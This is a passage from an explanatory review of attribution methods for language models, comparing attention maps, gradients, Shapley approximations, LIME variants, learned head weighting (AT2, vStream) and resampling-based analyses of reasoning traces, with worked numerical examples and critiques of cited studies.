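*Order in the Court* compared attention with LIME, Integrated Gradients, two fast approximations of Shapley values, and DeepLIFT, which assigns credit by comparing the model's activations with those for a reference input. It tested them on an LSTM and DistilBERT, using 500 texts from each of five datasets. Its measure of agreement was Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two methods rank every pair of words in the same order and 0 if they agree on half the pairs.

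Apart from attention, the methods agreed with an average tau of 0.43 on the LSTM but only 0.11 on DistilBERT. These averages exclude pairs of methods that share most of their code. A tau of 0.11 means that two methods order a pair of words the same way about 55 per cent of the time. On DistilBERT, attention rollout had a tau of 0.17 with the other methods, so it was no more of an outlier than they were. Low agreement with gradients had been one of Jain and Wallace's main arguments against attention, but on this transformer the same argument would count against every method in the comparison.

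The low figures exaggerate how different the explanations look. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) shows a film-review sentence in which nearly all the methods highlighted "technically", although their average tau was 0.01. Tau counts every pair of words equally, but most words in a sentence hardly matter. Suppose only two of 20 words are important, and two methods both rank those words first, in the same order, but order the other 18 at random. Of the 190 pairs, 153 consist of two unimportant words, so the expected tau is only about 0.19.

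More recent evidence suggests that explanations of generative models may be steadier than those of BERT-style models. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) made small changes to texts and checked whether leave-one-out still chose the same top five words. The overlap, where 1 means the same five words, averaged about 0.6 for BERT and RoBERTa and between 0.85 and 0.89 for generative models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. DistilBERT is a smaller relative of BERT, so part of the tools' disagreement on DistilBERT may come from unstable scores.

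Stable scores can still disagree. Chlenski and colleagues tested how well attention weights predict the effects of deleting sentences. Among five open models, the weights explained a median of at most 0.5 per cent of the variation in those effects, whether the researchers combined heads by the mean, the maximum or rollout. They compared attention in one model with deletion in another, so some of the gap could reflect differences between the models. But deletion effects in one open model explained a median of 40 per cent of the variation in another, which suggests that these differences are not the main cause. Signs also matter, because deleting a sentence can raise or lower the log-odds, while attention weights are never negative. The two could therefore correlate poorly even if the weights tracked the size of each effect.

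*Contribution Weights* (2026) measured how much worse language models predict text when they lose certain tokens. Its score, derived from the geometry of attention, identified both critical and dispensable tokens better than raw attention did on mathematics problems and web text.

Agreement can be much higher when two methods share a definition of absence. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) studied two small reasoning models that judged whether the writer of a personal story was in the wrong, as some prompts suggested. They trained a module to edit the model's internal vectors so that it behaved as if the prompt had gained or lost this suggestion. They used Integrated Gradients to score the edit at each position, then switched off ten edits per text, one at a time, and measured the effects. The median rank correlation between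 scores and effects was 0.58 for a Gemma 4 model and 0.68 for a DeepSeek model.

In earlier work, You and colleagues found almost no correlation between Integrated Gradients and leave-one-out for words in BERT. The newer experiment's result likely differs because its baseline for Integrated Gradients was a text without any edits, and its ablation set an edit to the same zero. But Im and colleagues chose five of the ten edits because they had the largest scores, which makes a clear ranking easier to obtain. The size of an edit alone also correlated with its effect, at 0.36 and 0.53.

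*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) also scored a model's internal features, in a sentiment task. Two gradient-based methods agreed strongly with each other and moderately with SHAP. Like the experiment with edits, this result is weak evidence about agreement on input words.

### When the tools answer different questions

Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements to five choices built into attribution methods: what it means for a feature to be absent, which reference the method compares the input with, which path it follows between the two, which altered inputs count as close to the original, and what quantity it passes back through the layers. If two methods differ in one of these choices, the question of which is correct usually has no answer, because each may be correct about something different.

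Even two exact calculations of Shapley values can disagree, because one may replace a missing word with a fixed reference while the other averages over words that fit the rest of the text. Suppose a model's output depends only on the word "San" in "San Francisco". With a blank as the reference, "San" gets all the credit. Because "Francisco" makes "San" nearly certain, averaging over plausible words gives "Francisco" about half the credit, even though the model ignores it. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two calculations give the same result only if the features are statistically independent, which words in a sentence are not.

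The choice of what replaces a removed word can matter as much as the choice of method. *LIME-LLM* (2026) keeps LIME's approach but has a language model fill the gaps with fluent text. On a measure of how well the scores rank the words, it did 34 per cent better than ordinary LIME on film reviews and 135 per cent better on a test of grammatical acceptability. A third version, which paraphrased the text freely, scored 0.439 on the film reviews, against 0.681 for the version with controlled replacements. Free paraphrasing changes several things at once, so its scores don't isolate the effect of one word.

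The tools may also disagree about generated text because they score different parts of it. Suppose again that a model repeats a person's year of birth from the prompt and then gives their age as 34. An attribution method that scores all earlier tokens may credit "34" mostly to the year in the model's own sentence. But deleting the year from the prompt and generating a new answer shows that "34" depended on the prompt. Both results are correct. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for reading credit given to generated tokens as an answer to a question about the prompt. It recommends stating the setting of each attribution and judging the method only within that setting.

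### When a tool errs

Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both approximate Shapley values, so when their results clearly differ, at least one of them is wrong. In Neely and colleagues' comparison, the average tau between them ranged from 0.04 to 0.18 across the five datasets on DistilBERT, but from 0.22 to 0.81 on the LSTM. Random ordering of unimportant words may account for some of this disagreement, but it would affect the LSTM as well. The approximations seem to fail on the transformer, although the comparison cannot show which of them is worse.

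Checking the total or repeating the analysis reveals errors from using too few points or runs. A bias toward certain positions or words is harder to notice because it produces the same wrong answer every time.

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, looked for such preferences by training classifiers on data with nothing to learn. Each text was a random sequence of 20 tokens, such as full stops and commas, with a random label. The researchers trained BERT and ModernBERT, a more recent relative, ten times each on every dataset, and recorded which token each of six methods ranked first. With no signal in any position, the top tokens should be spread evenly, so they measured the deviation from an even spread on a scale from 0 to 1.

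On sequences of full stops and commas, the plain gradient had a position bias of 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT, where it was strongly biased towards the start of the text. Integrated Gradients scored 0.11 and 0.16. On another dataset, in which every text contained a set of different punctuation marks in random order, the plain gradient's position bias for ModernBERT was only 0.05, but its bias towards particular marks was 0.56, against 0.18 for Integrated Gradients. A method's bias therefore also depends on the model and the data, so a user can't correct for it with one fixed adjustment.

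The plain gradient may still have been right despite these figures. Even a classifier that has learned nothing produces outputs, and those outputs may in fact be most sensitive to the first token. Kamp and colleagues also found that the method that differed most from the others was always the one with the highest position bias. This is not very surprising, because if most methods give a nearly even spread, any method far from an even spread is also far from the others.

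In their other experiment, Kamp and colleagues used classifiers that had learned almost perfectly to recognise statements about causes, with words such as "because" as clues. They joined three sentences of the same kind and presented them in all six possible orders. If the strongest clue decides the answer wherever it stands, the top-ranked word should fall in each position a third of the time. For BERT, it fell somewhat more often in the last sentence, especially in texts without causal statements. This could correctly reflect that BERT relies more on late sentences.

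The ModernBERT results are clearer evidence of an error. On texts with causal statements, one variant of SHAP had a position bias of 0.11 and LIME had one of 0.01, although both explained the same predictions. The model's own preferences therefore cannot explain the gap, but it could come from the different ways the two methods remove words rather than from a mistake by either.

Readers also make errors when they interpret the scores. In Tan and colleagues' study of model failures, two annotators independently classified what each attribution result showed. Before discussing the categories, they agreed on 71 per cent of 21 failures to follow instructions. After the discussion, their agreement across the study rose to 88 per cent, so some of the initial disagreement came from how they read the scores.

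## How can attention be merged with gradients or ablations into one score?

In the three-word classifier, the attention weights showed how much the head took from "popular", "dull" and "film", but not which way each word pushed the output. A gradient gives the direction of that push, and the size of its effect can be measured by ablation. Several research groups have therefore merged attention with one of the two, hoping for a score that is almost as quick to compute as an attention map and as faithful as slower methods.

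### Weighting attention by gradients

An influential design dates from 2021. Chefer, Gur and Wolf, in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, multiplied the gradient of each attention weight by its LRP relevance. In a second paper, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, replaced the relevance with the attention weight itself. For a model that reads only text, this simpler version has five steps:

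1. Run the model on the text and save the attention weights $A$ of every head.
2. Choose an output, run backpropagation and save $\nabla A$, the slope of that output with respect to each attention weight.
3. In each layer, multiply every weight by its slope, set negative products to zero and average over the heads. This gives one matrix per layer, $\bar{A} = \text{mean}_h\,(\nabla A \odot A)^+$.
4. Start with $R = I$, the identity matrix, and update it layer by layer from the first to the last: $R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}R$.
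5. Read the row of $R$ for the position from which the model makes its prediction.

In the three-word classifier, the slope of the output with respect to a word's attention weight is the word's push, so the product in step 3 is attention times value. To explain the verdict "negative", we reverse the signs and get −0.06 for "popular", 0.60 for "dull" and −0.05 for "film". Dropping the negative products leaves only "dull", whereas the attention map ranked "popular" first. The method also gives a score of zero to an attention sink, such as a start marker with a weight of 0.95 and a push of zero.

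Step 4 resembles attention rollout but doesn't assume that old and new content mix half and half. Take a model with two tokens and two layers. Suppose step 3 gives the second position a value of 0.3 for the first token in layer one. In layer two, it gives 0.1 for the first position and 0.2 for the second position itself. The first token's final score is then $0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.46$. The last term counts what the second position collected in layer one and used again in layer two.

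Setting negative products to zero can overstate a token's contribution. If a token has a product of 0.6 in one head and −0.6 in another, the two cancel, but the method replaces −0.6 with zero and gets an average of 0.3. Chefer and colleagues criticise rollout for highlighting tokens whose contributions should have cancelled out, but their own rule can make a similar error.

The original method was tested mainly on images, by masking each image's pixels from the highest score to the lowest and measuring the area under the classifier's accuracy curve. A smaller area means the method was better at finding the pixels that mattered. The area was 17.0 per cent for this method, 20.1 for rollout and 24.0 for the last layer's raw attention. Using only the last layer's gradients and relevance gave 18.0, so most of the improvement came from combining the two signals rather than tracing them through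 the layers. On film reviews classified by BERT, the method's top-ranked tokens overlapped more with the passages people had marked as reasons than those of any other method tested, which is evidence that its explanations are plausible to people but doesn't show that they are faithful to the model's reasoning.

### Adding Integrated Gradients at every layer

Mersha and Kalita (2026), in *Explainable AI*, extend this design with a method called CA-LIG. It applies Integrated Gradients to the internal vectors at every layer as well as to the input. The result is a signed relevance score for each token at each layer, which the method rescales to a fixed range and writes as $\hat{r}$. It then combines these scores with the attention gradients:

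$$\bar{A} = \text{mean}_h\big[\lambda\,(\nabla A \odot \hat{r}) + (1-\lambda)\,\hat{r}\,\big] + I$$

The method rescales each row and then multiplies the matrices of all layers, as in rollout. Its formula doesn't include the attention weights themselves, so a token that a head hardly attends to can get a high score if more attention to it would change the output a lot.

The setting $\lambda$ determines how much the attention gradients count. Mersha and Kalita used $\lambda = 1$ in all their experiments and describe it as a balanced fusion, but at that setting the second term disappears, leaving only the product. They therefore did not test any mixture of the two terms.

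The product can also have the wrong sign. Suppose we look for the words that push the three-word classifier towards a positive verdict. "Dull" has negative relevance and an attention gradient of −2, so the product is positive and "dull" appears to support that verdict. The formula as printed has this problem whenever both factors are negative. But the published pictures show words that count against the output in a different colour, so the code may treat signs differently.

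Mersha and Kalita applied CA-LIG to film reviews and newsgroup posts with BERT, to Amharic hate speech with two multilingual models, and to photographs. For text, their only numerical test was again overlap with passages that people had marked. CA-LIG beat raw attention, rollout, LRP, gradient times input and ordinary Integrated Gradients on this test. They tested faithfulness on photographs of cats and dogs by deleting the highest-scoring patches first. The area under the model's confidence curve (lower is better) was 0.215 for CA-LIG, 0.237 for the 2021 method and 0.346 for Integrated Gradients.

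This modest gain over the 2021 method takes far more computation. With 50 points at each of BERT-base's 12 layers, CA-LIG needs about 600 forward and backward passes per text, while the 2021 method needs one. Mersha and Kalita recommend CA-LIG for offline work such as audits, and they have not yet tried it on models that generate text.

### Learning which heads to trust

Gradient weighting calculates afresh for each text how much every head matters. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead estimate once, for a given model, how far to trust each head. Their method, AT2, scores a piece of the input $i$, which they call a source, as a weighted sum of the attention it receives:

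$$\tau_i = \sum_h \theta_h\, a_h(i)$$

Here $a_h(i)$ is the attention that head $h$ gives to the source while the model generates a statement, summed over the source's tokens and averaged over the statement's tokens. The sum runs over all heads in all layers. Each head has one coefficient $\theta_h$, so Llama-3.1-8B, with 32 layers of 32 heads, has 1,024 coefficients.

Suppose that one head gives source A a weight of 0.5 and source B 0.1, while another gives A 0.1 and B 0.8. B has the higher average attention, at 0.45 compared with 0.3 for A. Multiplying the first head's weights by a coefficient of 4 and the second's by 0.1, then adding the results for each source, gives scores of 2.01 for A and 0.48 for B, which reverses the ranking.

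The coefficients come from ablations. For each training example, the researchers let the model write an answer. They then hide a random selection of about half the sources by blocking all attention to them, and compute how likely the original answer is without them. They repeat this ablation 32 times per example. The surrogate model predicts each result by adding up the scores of the sources that are still visible. Training starts with equal coefficients, which is the same as average attention, and adjusts them to maximize the correlation between the predictions and the measured log-odds of the answer.

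Training AT2 on 2,000 examples takes 64,000 runs of the model. A method such as ContextCite needs no training but takes at least 32 runs for every new answer, so AT2 requires fewer runs overall after about 2,000 answers, or after 250 if the alternative uses 256 runs per answer.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini with news summaries and three sets of questions about supplied texts. They measured how far the answer's probability fell without the five top-ranked sources, and how well the scores predicted the effects of random ablations. On both measures, AT2 beat average attention and gradient length. It did about as well as surrogate models fitted separately to each example with many ablations. This held even for Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention performed badly. Chlenski and colleagues had found that attention averaged over heads explained almost none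 of the variation in deletion effects. AT2's results suggest that particular heads do carry useful information, which averaging hides.

One example shows what those heads attend to. Phi-3.5-mini had to find a kicker's shortest field goal in a report of a football match. One head in layer 19 put high weights on the three distances the answer mentioned (27, 21 and 25 yards), while two other heads attended to unrelated words. The heads with the largest coefficients were mostly in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but spread throughout Llama-3.1-8B, so there is no general rule about which layers to look at.

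Coefficients trained on a general set of instructions worked about as well as ones trained on the task itself, and those trained on single tokens also worked for sentences. Once trained, AT2 takes less than half the time of a forward pass and less than an eighth of the time of a backward pass.

AT2 is fast enough to use for pruning a model's context. In HotpotQA, each question comes with several passages, of which only two contain the necessary facts. The researchers let the model answer, kept only the passages with the highest AT2 scores and asked again. Across 4,000 questions, the second answers were better than the first, and better than those after pruning by average attention or by a surrogate model with 32 ablations. This shows that AT2 finds helpful passages, but it is less direct evidence about what produced the first answer, since a shorter context can itself improve a model's answers.

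### The limits of AT2

AT2 adds up separate scores, so it has the same difficulty as ContextCite with sources that matter only together or that can replace each other.

The attention weights also relate to everything the model might write next, not only to the token it picked. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns a probability of 0.5 to "cat" and 0.4 to "dog". Its heads will probably attend to the evidence for both, so an AT2 explanation of "cat" may include some of the evidence for "dog". A contrastive explanation, such as Yin and Neubig's, can separate the two sets of evidence.

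FlashAttention and similar fast programs never store the full table of attention weights because it takes too much memory. With these programs, AT2 must recompute the weights it needs from saved internal vectors. The speed figures above include this recomputation.

### From sentences to parts of an image

Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, use the same design for models that reason step by step about an image. Their system, vStream, groups the image into regions such as objects or blocks of text, then scores each region from the attention that region receives during a reasoning step, again with one coefficient per head. Training used 2,000 examples with 32 ablations each and took about four and a half hours on one graphics processor.

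On Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the rank correlation between predicted and measured ablation effects averaged 0.72 for vStream, 0.71 for AttnLRP and 0.40 for average attention. Random scores reached 0.31 rather than the expected value of about zero, so the differences between methods are more informative than the correlations themselves. vStream took 0.024 seconds for every ten tokens of reasoning, compared with 2.6 seconds for AttnLRP, so users can see vStream's scores while the model is still writing.

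vStream's coefficients transferred less well between tasks than AT2's. When tested on documents, vStream had a correlation of 0.54 after training on mathematics problems and 0.70 after training on documents. Training on a mixture of tasks removed the gap.

A more serious problem is that vStream's predictions of the ablation effects became less accurate about a fifth of the way through reasoning that led to a wrong answer. Kang and colleagues had trained vStream only on examples that the model answered correctly. They see the drop in accuracy as a possible early warning of failure, but measuring it requires the ablations that vStream is meant to replace. The drop also makes the scores less reliable when someone is trying to find out what went wrong.

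### Attention inside Shapley values

*Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) keeps the formula for Shapley values but replaces the model's output for each selection of words with a number computed from attention, which takes only one forward and one backward pass.

They first multiply each attention weight by its gradient, setting negative gradients to zero, and average the products over all heads and layers. This gives a table $M$, whose entry $M_{ij}$ describes how much position $i$'s attention to token $j$ supports the output. In the simplest version, the value of a selection $S$ is the sum of the entries for the classification token, from which BERT makes its prediction:

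$$v(S) = \sum_{i \in S} M_{\text{CLS},i}$$

Adding token $i$ to any selection raises this sum by $M_{\text{CLS},i}$, so the average rise is also $M_{\text{CLS},i}$. The Shapley formula therefore only rescales its input scores, as the researchers acknowledge.

Two other versions count the attention between pairs of tokens. One adds the entries in both directions, $M_{ij} + M_{ji}$, and has a shortcut that avoids trying every selection. The other takes the larger of the two entries. The shortcut also works for this version, because the larger of two fixed numbers is itself fixed, so each pair's value can be split equally between its two tokens. Eggen and colleagues say the shortcut doesn't apply here, and for longer texts they estimated this version from 100 random selections. The sampling probably hurt the results. On long film reviews, plain random sampling scored 0.060 on the test described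 below, against 0.125 for the version that adds both directions.

The researchers fine-tuned BERT models on short film-review sentences, long film reviews and news articles. They masked the top-ranked tokens and measured the average drop in the model's output for the predicted class, where a larger drop is better:

| Method | Short reviews (15 tokens or fewer) | Long reviews | News |
|---|---|---|---|
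| Attention summed over all positions | 0.072 | 0.046 | 0.030 |
| Attention from the classification token | 0.132 | 0.133 | 0.087 |
| Attention times gradient, all positions | 0.169 | 0.115 | 0.086 |
| Attention times gradient, classification token | 0.209 | 0.236 | 0.144 |
| SHAP | 0.216 | 0.178 | 0.156 |
| Exact Shapley values of the model's output | 0.301 | – | – |

The best attention-based method roughly matches SHAP with a fraction of the computation. On long reviews, it did better than SHAP in this test but worse in another, which checks whether the top-ranked tokens alone preserve the model's output. This method is the simplest version, in which the Shapley formula has no effect, so its advantage comes from using the classification token's attention and multiplying it by gradients.

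The exact Shapley values are well ahead because they use the model's outputs with different words missing. All three attention versions take their numbers from a single run on the full text, so they don't measure what the model does when a word is removed. The properties the formula guarantees apply to the attention table, not to the model.

### Attention inside concept tests

Eggen and colleagues also add attention to a method that measures how much a general concept, such as stripes, matters for a whole class of inputs. The original method trains a simple classifier to separate a model's internal vectors for examples with the concept from those for examples without it. The classifier yields a direction that represents the concept in the space of internal vectors. The concept's score is the share of inputs for which the gradient shows that a small step in that direction raises the output.

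The new version multiplies each token's gradient along the concept direction by the attention that token receives from the classification token. The average over tokens determines whether an input counts towards the share. Because the tokens keep separate values, the method can also map where in the input the concept mattered. Attention weights are never negative, so they can't change the sign of any one token's value, but they can change the sign of the average by giving some tokens more influence.

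The researchers tried this only on an image classifier. For each concept, they repeated the analysis 50 times with different comparison images and checked whether the score differed reliably from one half. These experiments can establish that a concept is associated with a class, but not whether weighting by attention makes the result more faithful or how the method would work on language models.

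### Choosing which heads to look at

A researcher can use attribution to pick a few heads and then look at their maps separately, instead of merging hundreds of maps. Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) did this in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, for translation models that must use earlier sentences to resolve an ambiguity. They used gradients to measure how each head's attention to the relevant words affected the model's preference for the right translation, for 50 kinds of ambiguity and four models. For three of the models, they also increased the attention directly, and the effects agreed with the gradient scores. The amount of a head's attention to those words did not necessarily relate to how well the model did, so a researcher who picks the heads with the most striking maps may pick the wrong ones.

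*Matryoshka Attribution* finds important heads by training. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, start with pairs of prompts that call for different answers. For example, one could start with "The article" and the other with "The articles", so that the next verb should be "is" in the first case and "are" in the second. Each component of the model, such as a head or a feed-forward block, has a score $s$. At every training step, the method draws a random budget $k$ and computes for each component

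$$\alpha = \sigma(s + c_k)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the constant $c_k$ makes all the $\alpha$ values add up to $k$. A component with an $\alpha$ of 0.9 keeps 90 per cent of its own output and takes the remaining 10 per cent from the run on the other prompt. Training raises the scores of components that help the model to keep favouring "is". Because the budget varies, the result is a full ranking, from which a researcher can take the top five heads or the top fifty.

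The method scored 5.6 on a public benchmark for finding the components responsible for a behaviour, and the runner-up scored 1.95. The benchmark measures how much of the log-odds for the right answer remains when only the top-ranked components keep their own outputs. A score far above 1 means that the log-odds are much higher in this setup than in the full model. Training rewards this, so heads that lower the log-odds end up at the bottom of the ranking. The maps of those heads also matter for understanding why a model was uncertain.

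A simpler method may be enough for choosing attention heads. Arora and colleagues compared rankings from several methods and found that the weaker gradient methods differed from their own mainly in how they ranked feed-forward blocks, not attention heads. All these rankings describe a whole task. For example, two heads of Llama-3.1-8B ranked highly in several arithmetic tasks, but that doesn't prove they determined the answer to a particular sum.

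### Why a head attends where it does

Even the right attention map shows only that a head attended to a word, not why. To explain why, Anthropic's *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025) breaks down the attention score. It describes each internal vector as a sum of features, directions that tend to have a recognisable meaning, such as "female" or "occupation". A separately trained model finds these features.

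Queries and keys are linear functions of the internal vectors. If the vector at position $i$ is a sum of features $d_a$ with strengths $\alpha_a$, and the vector at position $j$ is a sum of features $d_b$ with strengths $\beta_b$, the score splits into one term for each pair:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_a \sum_b \alpha_a \beta_b\, (W_Q d_a)\cdot(W_K d_b)$$

In the GPT-2 head discussed earlier, "She" gave much of its weight to "nurse". Suppose the pair "pronoun" and "person" adds 2.0 to the scores for both "nurse" and "doctor". That pair makes the head attend to people, but it can't explain why "nurse" gets more attention. If the pair "female" and "stereotypically female job" adds 1.5 for "nurse" and nothing for "doctor", that pair alone gives "nurse" about 4.5 times the weight of "doctor" ($e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$). This would be much better evidence of a stereotype than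 the attention map.

With 50 active features at each position, a single attention score involves 2,500 feature pairs. The features never add up exactly to the internal vector, so part of the score remains unexplained. The method also explains only which positions the head attends to, not what it copies from them.

### What a merged score hides

Suppose one word has an attention weight of 0.6 and a gradient of 0.1, while another has a weight of 0.01 and a gradient of 6. Multiplying weight by gradient gives 0.06 for both, so a heatmap would shade the two words alike. But the head gave the first word a lot of attention with little effect on the answer, while it gave the second almost none, and a little more could have changed the answer. Someone trying to fix a model that gave too little attention to an important word would need to tell these two cases apart.

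A score of zero is just as ambiguous. On the plateau in the soup review, the gradient is zero, so any score multiplied by it is also zero, even if the heads attended strongly to both adjectives. The attention map alone would at least have shown that the heads took information from them.

AT2 avoids this failure because its coefficients don't depend on the gradient at a single text. But AT2 learns to predict the effects of ablations, so its agreement with ContextCite on a new text doesn't independently confirm that a sentence mattered. Both methods define a sentence's importance by the effect of removing it and assume that these effects add up, so they can make the same mistakes.

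A single score that takes little compute is worth these losses when screening thousands of texts, but for one answer that matters, it makes sense to keep the attention weights, gradients and ablation effects in separate columns. This takes no extra computation if they were already computed for the merged score, and a word for which they conflict is a good one to examine first.

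## How are the tools used side by side on one model's reasoning?

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before it answers, often in hundreds of sentences, and each sentence becomes part of the input for the next. An explanation of the answer therefore has to cover the model's own text as well as the prompt. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) applied three methods to the same reasoning and compared the results instead of merging them. One method uses attention weights, and the other two are kinds of sensitivity analysis. The title refers to the few sentences that influence much of the later reasoning.

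They studied R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They ran it ten times on each of 1,000 mathematics problems and chose ten problems that it solved in 25 to 75 per cent of attempts, because replacing a sentence would never change the outcome if the model always solved the problem. For each problem, they kept one reasoning trace with a right answer and one with a wrong answer. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

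They scored whole sentences because a sentence is more coherent than a token and less likely than a paragraph to mix several steps. GPT-4o labelled each sentence by its function, such as stating a plan, recalling a fact, calculating or expressing doubt.

### Resampling from a sentence

A simple way to test how much a sentence in the model's reasoning matters is to stop the model just before and just after it, make it answer immediately each time, and compare the answers. By this measure, calculations matter most. But a sentence may lead the model to the right approach long before the decisive calculation. The immediate answers would then be wrong both before and after that sentence, so the sentence would seem to have no effect.

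Checking the answer after each step is a better way to find when the model settles on one. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, did this with answer logits and found that the model often switches to a stable answer in a single step, well before the reasoning ends. Stopping there shortened the reasoning by up to 55 per cent and hardly affected performance.

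Bogdan and colleagues instead let the model finish its reasoning. From each point in the trace, they generated 100 new continuations. Those that start after sentence $S_i$ keep it, while those that start just before it contain a new sentence $T_i$ in its place. Often $T_i$ means much the same as $S_i$, and the comparison then reveals little. They therefore used an embedding model to compare the two meanings and kept only the continuations in which $T_i$ was clearly different, written $T_i \not\approx S_i$. The counterfactual importance of $S_i$ is

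$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_i \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A_i)\,\big]$$

where $A_i$ stands for the final answers with the sentence and $A'_i$ for those without it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

$$D_{\text{KL}}[\,p\,\|\,q\,] = \sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

Suppose that without the sentence, 30 per cent of the continuations end in "19" and 70 per cent in "20", and that with it, 90 per cent end in "19" and 10 per cent in "20". The sentence's importance is then $0.3\log(0.3/0.9) + 0.7\log(0.7/0.1) \approx 1.03$.

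Plans and expressions of doubt, including decisions to go back, had higher counterfactual importance than recalled facts and calculations. The ranking was the opposite when measured from immediate answers. This is likely because an earlier plan often determines which calculation the model will do, so if a calculation were removed, the model would write much the same one again.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) criticise the measure in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* because it has no sign. In the example, the score would still be 1.03 if the sentence had cut the share of "19" from 70 to 10 per cent. A shift from one irrelevant wrong answer to another raises the score too. The estimate is also unreliable when few replacements differ in meaning, and Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge this for cases with fewer than about ten such replacements.

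Du and colleagues prefer to measure how much a step changes the probability of one chosen answer. They compare continuations that keep the step with all continuations from just before it. In one trace, two sentences began "Alternatively, maybe" and proposed looking for an error. One had no effect, and the other raised the probability of the final answer from about 52 to 94 per cent. Large effects like this are rare. In the responses of a small Qwen3 model with its reasoning mode switched off, only 1.8 per cent of steps clearly changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points. With the reasoning mode on, calculations were among the steps that most often changed it in correct responses. *Thought Anchors* found that calculations had low importance, but that may not hold for every model.

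A step can also be logically necessary and still score zero. If the model would always get a sum right, writing the sum down doesn't change the expected answer.

Resampling can also link a sentence to a later one. Bogdan and colleagues take the probability that a sentence similar to the later one appears with $S_i$ and subtract the probability that it appears without $S_i$. In a problem about counting digits in page numbers, "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" raised by 0.32 the probability of a sentence proposing to go through each step again.

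All this takes about 14,400 continuations for a trace of average length. Other methods besides the one in *Thought Anchors* also need many runs. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* proposes instead training small classifiers to predict a step's importance from the model's activations.

### Receiver heads

Bogdan and colleagues also looked for sentences that receive attention from much of the later text. For each attention head, they averaged the attention weights between the tokens in each pair of sentences. They then scored each sentence by the average attention it received from sentences at least four places later.

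In most heads, these scores are fairly even. In some, a few sentences score far higher than the rest, which gives the scores a high kurtosis, a measure of how extreme the outliers are. The researchers call these receiver heads. A head's kurtosis on half of the problems had a correlation of 0.67 with its kurtosis on the other half, so the same heads tend to have high kurtosis across problems. The 16 heads with the highest kurtosis also gave high scores to similar sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60. But the average for randomly chosen heads was 0.45, so much of this agreement is not specific to receiver heads.

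To test whether these heads matter for reasoning, Bogdan and colleagues switched off 512 of the model's 1,920 heads. Accuracy on 32 problems fell from 64 per cent to 28 per cent when they switched off receiver heads, and to 37 per cent when they switched off mostly other heads from the same layers. With 256 heads switched off, accuracy was 49 and 53 per cent respectively. Receiver heads therefore seem somewhat more important than others, but removing a quarter of a model's heads is too crude a test to confirm that the sentences receiver heads favour are the important ones.

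These heads attended most to plans, expressions of doubt and checks of earlier work, and little to calculations. Resampling, however, gave checks fairly low importance. A check that confirms an earlier result may attract attention from later sentences without changing the answer.

A sentence's position also affects its score. Attention weights add up to 1, so a sentence late in a trace has to share them with more sentences. But all the text after a late sentence is close to it, and attention heads tend to give more weight to nearby text. These two biases work in opposite directions, but they may not cancel out. Bogdan and colleagues corrected for position only by ignoring the nearest sentences, although their exploratory checks found no sign that position had produced the main results.

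### Blocking attention to a sentence

In the remaining method, Bogdan and colleagues left the text unchanged but blocked all attention from later tokens to one sentence, in every head and layer. They used KL divergence to measure how much this changed the model's predictions at each later token, then averaged the logarithms of the divergences over each later sentence.

Resampling and blocking treat the text between two sentences differently. Suppose a plan leads to a calculation, and the answer repeats the calculation's result. If resampling replaces the plan, the model may do a different calculation and reach a different answer. Resampling therefore measures the plan's total effect, including its effect through the calculation. If blocking hides the plan, the calculation is still in the text, and the model can copy the result from there. The plan then seems to matter little for the answer,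 because blocking is meant to measure only its direct effect.

Blocking does not fully isolate the plan's direct effect on the answer. It keeps the words of the calculation fixed, but the internal vectors at their positions normally contain information from the plan too. Hiding the plan changes those vectors, which may change the predicted answer even if no attention head at the answer's position attended to the plan.

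### Agreement between the methods

Bogdan and colleagues computed rank correlations separately for each trace and averaged them:

| Comparison | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver heads and resampling | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
| Receiver heads and blocking | 0.19 | 0.10 to 0.28 |
| Blocking and resampling | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.27 |
| Blocking and resampling, fewer than five sentences apart | 0.34 | 0.27 to 0.40 |

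The comparisons with receiver heads rank sentences by their average effect on later sentences, not on the final answer. The other two comparisons rank pairs of sentences.

The correlation with resampling was positive in 18 of the 20 traces for receiver heads and in 19 for blocking, so the agreement is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is weak. With a correlation of 0.20, two methods put a pair of items in the same order roughly 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With a correlation of 0.34, they do so just over 60 per cent of the time.

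Bogdan and colleagues consider the agreement between blocking and resampling substantial, given that the methods measure partly different effects and resampling is noisy. Total and direct effects should differ most for distant sentences, which fits the higher correlation between the two methods for nearby ones. Repeating the resampling on the same traces would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

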